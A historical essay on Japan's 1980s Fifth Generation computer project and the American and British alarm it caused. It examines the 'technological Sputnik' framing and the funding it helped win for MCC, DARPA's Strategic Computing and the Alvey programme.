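# Japan's Fifth Generation computer project as a "technological Sputnik": the 1980s alarm and its use today

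## What Japan announced in 1981 and 1982, and why it worried other countries

In 1982 the Japanese government launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year research programme to build parallel computers that reason by logic. Some commentators abroad likened it to Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. They meant that a foreign technical advance had shown their own country was falling behind, and that their country should respond with a national programme.

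Sputnik carried that meaning largely because of how the US government responded. Radio amateurs could pick up the satellite's signal, and nobody could dispute that the Soviet Union had got there first. In 1958 the government created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) inside the Defense Department, and the civilian space agency NASA. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing, describes both as responses to Sputnik, meant to regain technological leadership. Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act in 1958, which funded student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. People who invoked Sputnik in the 1980s were recalling a precedent for government spending as well as a scare.

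### The Tokyo conference and the plan

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which set Japan's industrial policy and paid for national research projects, sponsored the project. The planning went through the non-profit Japan Information Processing Development Center, whose report, JIPDEC (1982), is the main record of the proposals. From 1979 a committee under Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo considered what kind of computer the 1990s would need. It held well over a hundred meetings, according to a history by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers, in Kahaner (1993), *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. The name "fifth generation" followed the usual way of counting computers by their components, in which the first four generations used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very large-scale integrated circuits.

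The committee presented its ideas at an international conference in Tokyo from 19 to 22 October 1981. The invited lecturers came from the United States, Britain, France and West Germany. One of them was Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University, a pioneer of expert systems. These programs apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow field such as diagnosis or chemistry.

Judging by the transcript of the closing panel, the foreign guests were more curious than frightened. Norbert Szyperski, who chaired the West German computing research centre GMD, called the name a good marketing idea and doubted that Japanese companies would wait ten years to release products. John Riganati of the US National Bureau of Standards asked the planners to list what the project was not. A researcher from IBM said that some of the work would succeed and some would fail, as one should expect of basic research.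 Szyperski came closest to the later alarm when he said that Europeans would have to accept the new challenge.

S. Okamatsu, MITI's representative on the panel, said the project would spend three years on basic technology, four on subsystems, and three on combining the subsystems into a prototype. The government had provided ¥15 million for fiscal 1981, enough for further study. MITI had asked for about ¥500 million for the first full year and thought the first phase would need ¥10 billion. The Ministry of Finance had agreed to neither figure, and Okamatsu said the two ministries were arguing about the budget daily.

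Reports abroad gave much larger figures. In *The fifth generation*, an extract from their book on the project, Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) put government seed money at about $450 million over the decade and wrote that industry was expected to match or perhaps double it. *Supercomputers*, a May 1984 article in Physics Today, put the project at $500 million. At a typical rate for the time of about ¥230 to the dollar, $450 million is a little over ¥100 billion, some ten times what MITI hoped to get for the first phase. The reported figure was therefore a ten-year goal, and nearly all of it depended on budgets that the Finance Ministry had yet to see. MITI eventually spent about ¥8 billion on the first phase and about ¥54 billion over eleven years, roughly half the sum reported abroad. According to Furukawa's figures, the ministry paid that whole budget, though companies also lent staff.

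The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), which ran the project, opened in Tokyo on 14 April 1982. Its research director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, had resigned from a senior post at MITI's Electrotechnical Laboratory to take the job. When Feigenbaum and McCorduck visited that August, they found forty researchers at long tables in one room, with a couple of Apple IIs, a few minicomputers and some terminals. Fuchi had insisted that everyone but himself be under thirty-five. The researchers came for three years from eight companies (Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Mitsubishi, Matsushita, Oki, Sharp and Toshiba) and two national laboratories.

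Some of the companies had sent people only under pressure from MITI and expected the project to become an international embarrassment. A few of their researchers were unhappy enough to cause trouble in the first two months. This reluctance complicates the view, common abroad at the time, that Japan's government and industry acted as one. The evidence for it is fairly strong because it comes from two writers who were urging Americans to take the project seriously.

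### Computing by logic

The planners' technical bet was on logic programming, which means writing a program as logical statements from which the computer derives answers. The best-known language of this kind is Prolog, whose first version dates from 1972. Here is a complete Prolog program with two facts and one rule:

```
parent(aiko, kenji).
parent(kenji, yumi).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
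```

The first two lines state that Aiko is a parent of Kenji and that Kenji is a parent of Yumi. In the third line, `:-` means "if", the comma between the two conditions means "and", and capital letters stand for anyone. The line therefore means that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and that Y is a parent of Z. When a user asks `grandparent(aiko, Who)`, the system matches the question against the rule and sets X to Aiko, which leaves two conditions to prove. It looks for a child of Aiko and finds Kenji, then looks for a child of Kenji and finds Yumi. It answers Yumi, although the programmer never entered the fact that Aiko is Yumi's grandparent or wrote a procedure for finding it.

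An expert system's rules have much the same "if" form, so a machine built to run logic quickly ought to run expert systems quickly too. The planners imagined large stores of such knowledge ("knowledge bases") from which the machine would draw inferences. They therefore measured speed in logical inferences per second rather than arithmetic operations per second. One inference is roughly one step of the kind in the example.

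The plan included parallel machines partly because of a limit of ordinary computers. These follow a design associated with the mathematician John von Neumann, in which a single channel connects one processor to its memory. Operations pass through that channel more or less one at a time, and Physics Today reported that designers generally thought such machines were approaching their limits. ICOT was considering a machine with many processors and memory units interspersed.

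The other reason was that many processors can share the search in a logic program. If Aiko had four children, the system would have four branches to search for grandchildren. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) explains that standard Prolog follows one branch to its end, then backs up and tries the next. But the branches do not depend on one another, so four processors could take one each. In a knowledge base with thousands of rules, the number of branches grows very fast, and so, in principle, does the gain from adding processors. The committee's target was a prototype with about 1,000 processors, making between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second. ICOT's first single-processor machine, which was running in December 1983, made 30,000 a second, according to the computer scientist Brian Gaines in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*.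 Even the lower end of the target was more than 3,000 times as fast.

At the 1981 conference, I. Toda of the Japanese telephone company NTT objected that it would be extremely difficult to start by designing a general-purpose machine in a field where nobody had much experience. Toda advised building systems for particular applications first and developing the general design from them. Closing the session, Moto-oka conceded that neglect of applications seemed to be the main criticism of the project, and attributed the neglect to a lack of resources.

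The planners wanted computers to accept speech and natural language because they expected most users in the 1990s to have no training in computing. Existing machines took in and gave out information in very few forms, while people communicate by talking, drawing and writing. JIPDEC also noted that software had become more expensive to develop than hardware, and the planners hoped that a computer could eventually write its own programs from a description in ordinary language. All of this depended on the knowledge base, since a machine cannot interpret a spoken request without knowing something about its subject.

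Gaines suspected that the project had a commercial motive. The semiconductor industry was already making about 25 chips a year for every person on earth, and the chips were growing more powerful. In the long run, he reasoned, only consumers could absorb that output, and they would buy computers only if the machines were easy enough for anyone to use. Gaines was an outsider, and the planners' summary does not put the case this way, but his reconstruction explains why a trade ministry might care about speech recognition.

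### Why Japan wanted it

The planners gave both economic and social reasons for the project. Japan had little land, energy or raw material, and JIPDEC described an educated workforce as the country's one precious asset. Computers had raised productivity in factories but had done little for farming, fishing, distribution or public services. The population was ageing quickly, and medical and welfare costs were rising with it. The planners expected the new machines to help with all of these problems, and also with saving energy and translating between languages.

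They also wanted international standing. The committee wrote that Japan had become an economic power and no longer needed to chase more advanced countries. Leading a field would help it meet its international responsibilities and give it bargaining power. Okamatsu described MITI's computer policy until then as catching up, meaning that Japan developed technologies after other countries had announced them. The Fifth Generation project was to be a complete break with that policy.

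The project was partly a response to the charge that Japan copied other countries' technology. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote in a draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) that many people, including Japanese, thought the country had relied too heavily on imported science, and that this had harmed its self-respect and technological independence. He saw the project as an attempt to end that reliance. Feigenbaum's talks with Fuchi gave him the same impression, that Fuchi despised the copycat stereotype and meant to disprove it. Prolog, the programming language chosen for the project, itself came from France and owed much of its theory to work in Britain, but the plan was original in that nobody had tried to build a whole line of computers on it.

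Japan wanted to lead, but it did not seek secrecy. MITI invited foreigners in at the planning stage, promised to keep releasing information, and spoke of international cooperation. On the panel, Jacques-Louis Lions, president of the French computing institute INRIA, asked whether a country that cooperated would get access to all of the results, and what would happen once the work came close to commercial products. None of the later panellists answered him directly.

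### The other Japanese computer project

In January 1982, three months before ICOT opened, MITI started a separate effort, the National Superspeed Computer project, to develop supercomputers. The word then meant machines for very fast numerical calculation, which laboratories used for weather forecasting, aircraft design and nuclear weapons. The goal was 10 billion arithmetic operations a second by fiscal 1989, about a hundred times the speed of the American Cray-1. *Overview of scientific computing system*, a conference paper on the project, gives the budget as ¥23 billion, or about $100 million, but a 1983 Los Alamos briefing in the CIA's files put it at $200 million.

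| | Fifth Generation project | Superspeed project |
|---|---|---|
| Start | April 1982 | January 1982 |
| Purpose | Reasoning from stored knowledge | Numerical calculation |
| Speed target | 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second | 10 billion arithmetic operations a second |
| Budget as reported abroad | $450–500 million | $100–200 million |
| American machines nearest in kind | Specialised Lisp computers | Cray-1, Cyber 205 |

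Only the Superspeed project aimed at a market that American companies already held. The machines most like ICOT's were computers built to run Lisp, the main American language for artificial intelligence, and they had a small, specialist market. Much of the press still treated the two projects as one, as Gaines complained in 1984.

Careful publications also blurred the two projects. Physics Today listed them separately but gave the Fifth Generation machines the high-speed circuits, such as Josephson junctions, that Gaines assigned to the Superspeed project. *Japanese supercomputer technology*, a paper by Los Alamos researchers in *Science* in December 1982, named both projects and warned that if they succeeded, American economic and military research might come to depend on foreign supercomputers. That fear made sense for the numerical machines, but much less for ICOT, a research institute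 working on Prolog. A reader who merged the projects would have wrongly thought that ICOT threatened Cray. Part of the confusion may have started in Tokyo, because Moto-oka's committee had discussed scientific supercomputers as one of five possible directions before it chose inference.

### Cars, video recorders and memory chips

The ten-year plan alarmed other countries, even though its budget had not been approved, because Japanese industry had just been so successful in other markets. In 1980 Japan overtook the United States as the world's largest carmaker, and in May 1981, five months before the Tokyo conference, its government agreed under American pressure to limit car exports to the US. Japanese companies made nearly all the video recorders that Americans bought. They had also started making memory chips, which American firms had pioneered, and were doing especially well with the newest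 type, which held 64 kilobits. By March 1982 a Japanese business weekly was reporting that MITI was surprised by criticism of these exports. The article appears in a translated digest among the CIA's released papers.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck relied on Ezra Vogel's admiring *Japan as Number One*, which credited Japan's success to a "group-directed quest for knowledge". By that account, a national project to mass-produce machine reasoning was the natural next step after cars. Gaines argued more simply that Japan's record in cars and semiconductors made its announced plans in high technology credible.

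Japan's success in cars and memory chips gave other countries some reason to expect the Fifth Generation project to succeed, but not a strong one. Japan had won those markets by making existing products better and more cheaply, whereas this project required it to invent a new one. It also had no comparable record in large computers. As late as May 1984, Physics Today reported that American industry had built 85 of the 87 most powerful computers in the non-communist world.

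## How the project came to be compared with Sputnik, 1982 to 1984

Computer scientists were the first Americans to raise an alarm. At the Tokyo conference in October 1981, Feigenbaum praised Japan's project and called for more international collaboration, but as soon as he got home he began visiting computer science departments around the country, at his own expense, to warn them about the project. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey 2018), an essay on the booms and slumps of American AI, takes this story from Feigenbaum's 2007 interview with the Computer History Museum.

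Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, reacted in much the same way. "I got on the horn and started screaming," he recalled (Roland and Shiman 2002, *Strategic Computing*). He wrote to the presidents of computer companies and went to see the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. He feared that the Japanese would take American advances in chips, computer design and AI and bring them to market first. In August 1982 David Brandin, president of the computing society ACM, wrote a letter to members titled "The Challenge of the Fifth Generation", whose tone Garvey finds hysterical.

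The White House was slower to react. Its science office convened a committee on supercomputers on 24 January 1983, but the members' views "differed dramatically" and they reached no consensus, according to a memo written two days later and now in the CIA's files. The memo's author, who worked on the staff coordinating the intelligence agencies, saw no strong commitment to "any concentrated reaction to the potential Japanese computer project".

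The mood in Congress was different. That April, Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that the administration seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". "Look what they have done to us in the automotive industry," he said, and predicted that they would do the same in computers. Roland and Shiman trace much of the concern in Congress to Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book, but Battista spoke about four months before newspapers were reviewing it, so some of the concern seems to have come before the book.

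### The argument of the book

In 1983 Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World*. They wrote that land, labour and capital had made nations rich in the past, but that future wealth would depend on "information, knowledge, and intelligence". They pointed to the American workforce, nearly 40 per cent of which worked to feed the country in 1900, but only 3 per cent by the 1980s. Labour economists expected the share of factory operatives to fall in the same way, from 25 per cent to 4 or 5 per cent in less than fifty years. Most people would then work in services or with information.

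Feigenbaum and McCorduck expected reasoning computers to raise the output of these workers, from professionals to billing clerks, by orders of magnitude. They also expected manufactured goods to improve, because engineers could put more knowledge into designing them. A lead in such computers would therefore become a lead in other industries. They compared the expert systems of the day to the hand-built cars of 1890, and thought Japan had seen how to mass-produce such systems.

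They wrote that Japan had understood all this before anyone else and also needed it more, because it had so few natural resources that its survival as a nation was at stake. Garvey quotes their conclusion that Japan meant to dominate the existing computer industry, establish a "knowledge industry" and "thereby become the dominant industrial power in the world". They added that even partial success would put Japan far ahead in the information business, so it was hard to dismiss the danger just by doubting that the project would meet its targets.

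Feigenbaum and McCorduck estimated that the United States, which had invented the technology, still led by two or three years. But it had no national plan, while Britain and France were preparing theirs. Information technology was halving in price and doubling in power about every two years, so a lead of that length could soon matter little. "We are squandering our lead at the rate of one day per day," they warned. *The great race*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of 12 August 1983, quoted that line. They also warned that the country risked becoming "the first great postindustrial agrarian society" if it did nothing.

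Feigenbaum and McCorduck concluded that Americans should mount "a large-scale concentrated project of our own", for national defence as well as the economy. They called it "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". According to The Christian Science Monitor, they set out five options: muddling through, forming industrial consortia, entering a joint venture with the Japanese, concentrating on software, or founding a national laboratory for knowledge technology. They strongly favoured the laboratory, which was a smaller project than the shuttle comparison suggested. This difference may explain why reviewers disagreed about how much Feigenbaum and McCorduck were asking for.

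The argument is weakest on Japan's intentions. MITI's own documents show that its planners wanted to lead a field and gain bargaining power from it. But the project included no plans for commercial products, as Garvey points out, and the authors inferred that it was a bid for industrial supremacy. They also estimated that the United States was ahead, which makes the case quite unlike Sputnik. In 1957 the Soviet Union had a satellite in orbit and the United States did not, whereas in 1983 Japan had a ten-year plan and an institute with about forty researchers.

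### Hearings and headlines

Feigenbaum took the same case to the House Committee on Science and Technology in 1983. "The era of reasoning machines is inevitable," he told the members. "It is the manifest destiny of computing." He recommended DARPA as one of the bodies that could answer the Japanese challenge, and compared it to MITI. He probably spoke at the hearings that two of the committee's subcommittees held on 29 and 30 June, which the government printed as *Japanese technological advances and possible United States responses using research joint ventures* (1984). Judging by the title, the members were considering whether rival companies should do research together, a much more modest response than a space programme. Roland and Shiman report that other computer scientists derided Feigenbaum as "chicken little", the nursery-tale bird who thinks the sky is falling, but that Congress believed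 him.

*Newsweek* ran a cover story on the subject on 4 July. Newspapers reviewed the book in August and mostly accepted its premise. *Fifth Generation (Book Review)* (Schlossstein, 1983), in the *Dallas Morning News*, began with Japan's victories over China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, moved on to cars, steel and memory chips, and presented AI as "yet another challenge from Japan". Schlossstein, a consultant on East Asian business, had a novel about Japan's drive for supremacy in high technology due out that October.

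Don Fuqua, a Florida Democrat who chaired the House science committee, opened its hearings on supercomputers in November 1983. According to Physics Today, he spoke of "the desire to be number 1" and said that "Japan is threatening our entire computer industry". Japan's direct competition in supercomputers came from its Superspeed project, which was separate from the Fifth Generation project, but Fuqua's warning covered the whole computer industry.

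Physics Today also reported that Dertouzos, in *Newsweek*, had described the threat as another Pearl Harbor waiting to happen. This is Physics Today's paraphrase, and his own words may have been milder or stronger. The date is also slightly uncertain, because Physics Today placed the remark a few weeks before the November hearings, whereas the *Newsweek* cover story had appeared four months before them.

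The word "sputnik" appeared at about the same time in the title of a trade article, *Intelligent supercomputers: the Japanese computer sputnik*, which the *Journal of Information and Image Management* published around 1 November 1983. The article came from the Planning Research Corporation, a contractor in McLean, Virginia. According to the abstract, the Fifth Generation project had a "pronounced effect" on the American computer industry, and companies were intensifying their research on machines that combined new computer designs with AI software. The abstract mentions no government programme, so "sputnik" here seems to have meant a shock to American business, without the demand for federal action that the comparison often implies.

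The alarm reached other English-speaking countries through the book's 1984 British edition. The electronics entrepreneur Clive Sinclair endorsed the book, writing that the century had no greater battleground and that the losers would be "out of the game". *Computers that think in Japanese*, Birss's review in *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, on 12 May 1984, described the book as a call to arms and more a polemic than a treatise. Birss still thought it achieved its aim, and wanted New Zealand to do more for its own few AI researchers.

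### The critics

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, who had written the conversational program ELIZA in the 1960s, reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books on 27 October 1983. He argued that reasoning machines had been promised before. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had written that machines which "think", "learn" and "create" already existed, and that within a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Weizenbaum remarked that if this had been true, the Japanese would have had little left to do. He expected them to build some remarkable hardware in the coming decade, but nothing radically ahead of American designs. He thought the prospects of full success were very dim if words like "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings.

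Weizenbaum also questioned the motives of Feigenbaum and McCorduck. Feigenbaum had co-founded two companies that sold AI software, and DARPA had spent about $500 million on computer research, which had greatly benefited people in his field. The book quoted a Pentagon official who would fund an American Fifth Generation project if someone could think of a good defence application. Feigenbaum and McCorduck insisted that there were other compelling reasons, but Weizenbaum found none in the forty pages that followed. He concluded that smarter weapons were close to the book's real purpose. Its chapter on defence argued that computers could take over the kind of battle management that had recently helped Israel shoot down 79 Syrian aircraft without losing any of its own.

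Weizenbaum was right about the old promises. He was less fair about motives, because he dismissed in half a sentence the loss of the computer market, which was the authors' main reason for wanting a programme. The record of 1958 also did not establish what computers could do in 1983, when some companies were already paying for expert systems.

John McCarthy drafted his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* in November 1983, and *Reason* magazine printed it in April 1984. He expected the Japanese to succeed in building parallel machines for logic programming, which he considered straightforward engineering. He doubted the larger goals because they needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. His own speciality was giving programs common sense, the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing it. When he visited ICOT, he asked who was working on this and was told that no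 one was.

McCarthy thought that the project had been announced just when Western countries were ready for "another bout of viewing with alarm". Journalists had tired of the energy crisis, and AI was getting the round of publicity it seemed to get every seven years. Western computer scientists were using the occasion to spur on their colleagues and governments, in "apocalyptic language" that implied only one country's computer industry could survive. He added in notes at the end of the draft that journalists conventionally held readers' attention by threatening them with death.

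McCarthy argued that an American programme modelled on Apollo, the moon project, would go wrong. Apollo's managers had a fairly precise plan and needed no new scientific discoveries, so they could pursue what was in the plan and cut everything else. Cutting research that way would have been disastrous in AI, because nobody could tell in advance which work would matter. McCarthy preferred that researchers propose their own goals and compete for money. He noted that the government had turned down the approach behind modern integrated circuits when its inventors sought support in 1960. He did credit Feigenbaum and McCorduck with being "properly cautious" about the form an American project should take.

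McCarthy objected to central direction and wanted more money for basic research. Like Feigenbaum, he led a field that depended on government grants, and he would have benefited from a scheme that funded researchers' own proposals. But his argument about Apollo does not depend on who made it, and it applies to any attempt to copy the American response to Sputnik in a field that lacks the basic science.

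George Keyworth, the Reagan administration's science adviser, refused to copy Japan's project. He told Congress that American companies could stay ahead without a "crash" programme or a new Manhattan Project, although some witnesses predicted that Japan would overwhelm the American supercomputer industry. He said the government would let companies decide which technologies and markets to pursue. It would keep buying supercomputers for its own laboratories, support prototypes and help more researchers get access to large machines. Keyworth did admit one urgent problem, for which he saw no quick fix. American universities had awarded only 225 doctorates in computer science and engineering the year before, and companies had hired nearly all of the graduates.

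Physics Today reported that two expert panels on supercomputing, one convened by Keyworth himself, also did not recommend a national programme like Japan's or Britain's. In his refusal, however, Keyworth was defending a lead in "ever-faster, general-purpose computing machines", which had little bearing on the reasoning machines in Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book. He did not speak for the whole administration either, since DARPA was meanwhile citing Japan to support its own budget request.

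### Which comparisons people made

No one has yet found a speech, article or piece of testimony from 1981 to 1985 that uses the exact phrase "technological Sputnik" for the project. Someone may still have used it, since a passing remark could be in the *Congressional Record* or the 476-page printed record of the June 1983 hearings. The closest wording with a firm date is "the Japanese computer sputnik", from a trade article, and one article is slim evidence that the comparison was common.

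| Date | Source | Comparison | What it described |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Feigenbaum and McCorduck, quoted by Garvey | "space shuttle program" | The American programme they wanted |
| 1983 | Dertouzos in *Newsweek*, paraphrased by Physics Today | Pearl Harbor | The threat from Japan |
| October 1983 | Weizenbaum in The New York Review of Books | The moon landing | The programme he took the authors to want |
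| November 1983 | *Intelligent supercomputers* | "the Japanese computer sputnik" | The Japanese project |
| November 1983 | McCarthy's *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* | "Apollo-style project" | An American programme he expected to fail |
| May 1984 | Keyworth, reported by Physics Today | The Manhattan Project | An American programme he refused |
| 2018 | Garvey | "akin to the launch of Sputnik" | The Japanese project, as the book presented it |

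Most comparisons in the 1980s were to earlier American programmes and described what the United States should or should not do next. Only Dertouzos and the trade article drew a comparison with the Japanese project itself. Pearl Harbor differs from Sputnik as a comparison because it suggests an attack by a particular enemy on an unprepared country.

Garvey's phrase about Sputnik is a historian's summary written 35 years later. He supports it by quoting the line about the space shuttle, which suggests that he found nothing closer in the book. The summary reasonably describes how the argument worked, since Feigenbaum and McCorduck did present a foreign technical effort as a reason for a national programme, as Sputnik had been. But it isn't evidence that Americans were using the phrase in 1983.

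### A threat in place of a promise

Garvey's larger claim is that Feigenbaum warned of a Japanese threat because American AI researchers' promises were no longer credible. In the late 1950s and 1960s, researchers won money from ARPA by promising machines that would soon match people. The machines did not arrive, and the agency cut its funding in the early 1970s. On this account, officials who no longer believed such promises might still pay to stop Japan from building intelligent machines first.

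Feigenbaum's own account supports part of this. In the 2007 interview he recalled that the audiences he wanted to reach were "quite interested, at the time, in the surge of Japan". Asked whether the book had helped start DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, he said it "had a huge influence in that", "got congressional staffs behind that" and "definitely helped sell that project".

The quotations do not show that he planned it that way, or that he exaggerated a danger he did not believe in. He could have thought that Japan was a serious competitor and also seen that saying so would bring in money. He could also have praised the project to its hosts while worrying about it at home, though his change of tone after Tokyo looks suspicious. The interview was also 24 years after the book came out, and authors tend to remember their books as influential.

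The claim that artificial intelligence had no credibility in the early 1980s is also exaggerated. Roland and Shiman found that DARPA's computing office had restored much of its research funding after 1979. Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book still promised robots to keep old people company, mechanical doctors and newspapers that learned their readers' tastes. The threat depended on such promises, because only someone who thought reasoning machines were possible had reason to fear that Japan would build them.

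Feigenbaum's warning about Japan had one advantage over Simon and Newell's promise about what computers would do within ten years. Critics could hold Simon and Newell to their promise, but Feigenbaum would not have broken his word if the Japanese fell short.

Garvey's explanation fits the research community as a whole better than it fits one man's strategy. Dertouzos and Brandin raised the alarm before the book appeared, and McCarthy noticed at the time that colleagues were using Japan to press their governments. Roland and Shiman write that when DARPA's managers toured the country to discuss a large new programme, even researchers who were less worried about Japan supported it because they realised the money would benefit them all.

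## What the alarm paid for, 1982 to 1993: MCC, Strategic Computing and Alvey

Popular histories often say the Fifth Generation project provoked three Western programmes: MCC, a research consortium of American companies; DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative; and Britain's Alvey Programme. The companies had formed MCC by January 1983 and the Alvey committee reported in October 1982, so neither can have been a response to Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book, which came out in 1983. But both came after the Tokyo conference of October 1981, so the Japanese project itself could have prompted them.

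### MCC

Early in 1982 William Norris, chairman of the computer manufacturer Control Data, called 18 industry leaders to a meeting in Orlando, partly because of Michael Dertouzos's warnings about Japan, according to Roland and Shiman. The meeting led to the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, or MCC, which settled in Austin, Texas. Companies paid $150,000 to join, later $1 million, and then chose which research to fund. They could pick from computer-aided design and manufacturing, computer architecture, software, and chip packaging. For three years, only the companies that had funded a piece of research could license its patents. MCC opened in September 1983 with 19 members, and by 1985 it had 21 and a research budget of nearly $70 million.

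Norris and his colleagues were copying a Japanese method of joint research that predated the Fifth Generation project. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, describes how MITI tried in 1971 to merge Japan's six main computer companies into three. When they refused, it gave them grants to do research in pairs. A later joint project on memory chips, begun in 1975, worried foreign manufacturers because it led to products that competed with theirs. By 1982, American chip companies were already setting up other joint ventures, including a cooperative of forty firms that paid for semiconductor research in universities. The Fifth Generation project helped Norris bring people together, but Japan's success in chips was probably the better reason for them to stay involved.

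Antitrust law was an obstacle to joint research. IBM and AT&T declined to join MCC in 1982, and one explanation is that both had just emerged from long Justice Department cases. A company that lost a private antitrust suit normally had to pay three times the damage it had caused. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced this to the actual damage for joint research ventures that registered with the government. It also required courts to weigh a venture's effects on competition before condemning it. More than 173 ventures had registered by 1991. The law came too late to explain MCC's founding, but it was an inexpensive response to Japanese competition and covered every industry.

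### Strategic Computing

Robert Kahn, who first proposed what became Strategic Computing, had wanted more money for computer research since before the Tokyo conference. He took over DARPA's computing office in 1979 on condition that its budget would grow. Roland and Shiman report that the federal share of national spending on such research had fallen from about two-thirds in the 1950s to 15 per cent. Kahn thought this was a bad time to be short of money, because chips, parallel computers and AI all seemed ready for large advances. The Japanese announcement gave him another reason to seek more, and his proposal happened to reach Robert Cooper, DARPA's new director, the same autumn.

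In his first written draft, of September 1982, Kahn asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years. He justified the sum by citing competition with Japan, which he believed planned to outspend the United States five to one on some kinds of AI. He called the field "the last bastion of U.S. leadership" in computing. But when he revised the draft in May 1983, he replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the main foreign rival.

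Kahn would have preferred to fund the underlying research and let the uses emerge, but Cooper thought Congress would want to know what it was buying and pressed him for military applications. In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had a colleague, Lynn Conway, rewrite the plan. The final version promised three applications: a vehicle that could scout without a driver, a computer assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

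DARPA's plan of 28 October 1983 begins with the military's needs. One of its examples is a radar meant to track every aircraft in range. In a recent conflict, enemy pilots approached in groups of four and then split off in four directions. The radar's computer kept following the middle of each group until it had lost all four planes. The troops using it could see what was wrong but had no way to tell the computer, and programmers at home took several days to fix it. DARPA wanted machines that could adapt to such surprises. The planners also expected "enormous new commercial markets" for American companies, but they did not name Japan in the summary or in the chapters on military needs, technical opportunities and management. They proposed spending about $600 million over five years, including $50 million in the first year, $95 million in the second and $150 million in the third.

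Japan mattered more when DARPA took the request to Congress. Anthony Battista, the congressional aide who had warned Cooper about Japan in April 1983, recommended "a substantially higher" amount than $50 million. Congress approved the programme in the defence appropriations act, which President Reagan signed on 8 December 1983.

Cooper and Kahn did not share Battista's fear. Both had visited the project in Japan and come home thinking the Japanese were far behind the United States and had chosen the wrong technical path. They used the threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later told Roland and Shiman, adding that he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. He also said he had gone to Japan to collect material to support the argument.

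Cooper was speaking after the Japanese project had disappointed its backers, and hindsight may have made him remember more scepticism than he felt. But Battista had complained to him in person at the time that DARPA did not seem worried, which supports Cooper's account. Even so, the case was probably not entirely cynical, because Kahn had used the argument about Japan in a draft meant for his own director, and Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer, was genuinely concerned about the Fifth Generation project.

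Feigenbaum's later claim that the book helped sell the programme is plausible if it refers to the last few months. The book could not have inspired Kahn's first draft, which he wrote a year before the reviews appeared, or DARPA's $50 million request, which was before Congress by April 1983. It could have helped win votes between August and December, but Roland and Shiman report that Cooper had sounded out influential members before the plan was finished and found them receptive. Some version of Strategic Computing would probably have gone ahead without Japan, given Kahn's persistence and the Reagan administration's growing defence budgets, though it might well have been smaller.

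### Alvey

Britain's link to the Japanese project was the most direct of the three. MITI invited the Department of Industry to send observers to the Tokyo conference, and the department sent six people, three of them professors of computing or engineering. The Japanese hoped that foreign academics would join the research. Many in British industry saw this as what Keliher calls a "bare-faced attempt at intellectual exploitation". The British computer manufacturer ICL was already negotiating with Fujitsu, and those talks suggested collaboration would work only in narrow areas that individual companies agreed on. The British decided to imitate Japan's approach instead of joining its project.

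Some British researchers were already seeking a national programme before the team left for Tokyo. In August 1981 Donald Michie of Edinburgh and Robert Kowalski of Imperial College, whose work had helped found logic programming, were discussing a special programme in expert systems with the Science and Engineering Research Council, which funded university research. In September the council's engineering board planned to cut its spending on microelectronics by 25 per cent over five years. Laurence Clarke of the electronics company GEC, who chaired one of the council's committees, set out to stop the cut. He and David Thomas, who worked at one of the council's laboratories, decided that the best way was to ask for something much larger. The council then told Clarke's committee to find the money elsewhere, and that only a national initiative was likely to get it.

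The Tokyo team returned with a good argument for such an initiative. In January 1982 all six members joined Clarke, Thomas and others for a four-day workshop in Abingdon, where they proposed a programme of about £250 million over five years, centred on AI. Keliher concludes that the struggle over research grants had by then become part of a British response to Japan. At the end of the month officials presented the idea to company directors in London, and those present asked for a committee of inquiry. The government appointed one under John Alvey, senior technical director of British Telecom.

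The official British explanation mentioned both Japan and problems at home. In July 1982 the minister John Butcher told Parliament that the term "fifth generation" came from Japan, that British support for such technology was "rather fragmentary", and that the technology would probably matter a great deal to the country's industry (Hansard, 1982). *UK response to the 'fifth generation'* (Alvey, 1983) presented the committee simply as an answer to the Japanese programme.

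The government accepted most of the plan in April 1983. It would pay £200 million of the £350 million cost, a much smaller share than the 90 per cent Alvey's committee had wanted, and companies would pay the rest. The Department of Industry provided £110 million, the research council £50 million and the Ministry of Defence £40 million. The decision was odd for Margaret Thatcher's government, which said the state should not pick winners. The Japanese example may have made it easier to justify, although Kenneth Baker, the minister for information technology, already favoured support for industry.

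Japan had less influence on what the Alvey programme funded. By 1987 more than £70 million of public money had gone to custom-designed chips, which had little to do with machines that reason. The industrialist who prepared the chip section of Alvey's report told Keliher that he had refused to start from scratch because companies had already drafted a suitable programme for Europe. This was ESPRIT, the European Community's collaborative research scheme, which the industry commissioner Étienne Davignon conceived in 1979 and developed with twelve large companies. It was therefore under way before Japan announced its project, although its planners were worried about Japanese and American competition.

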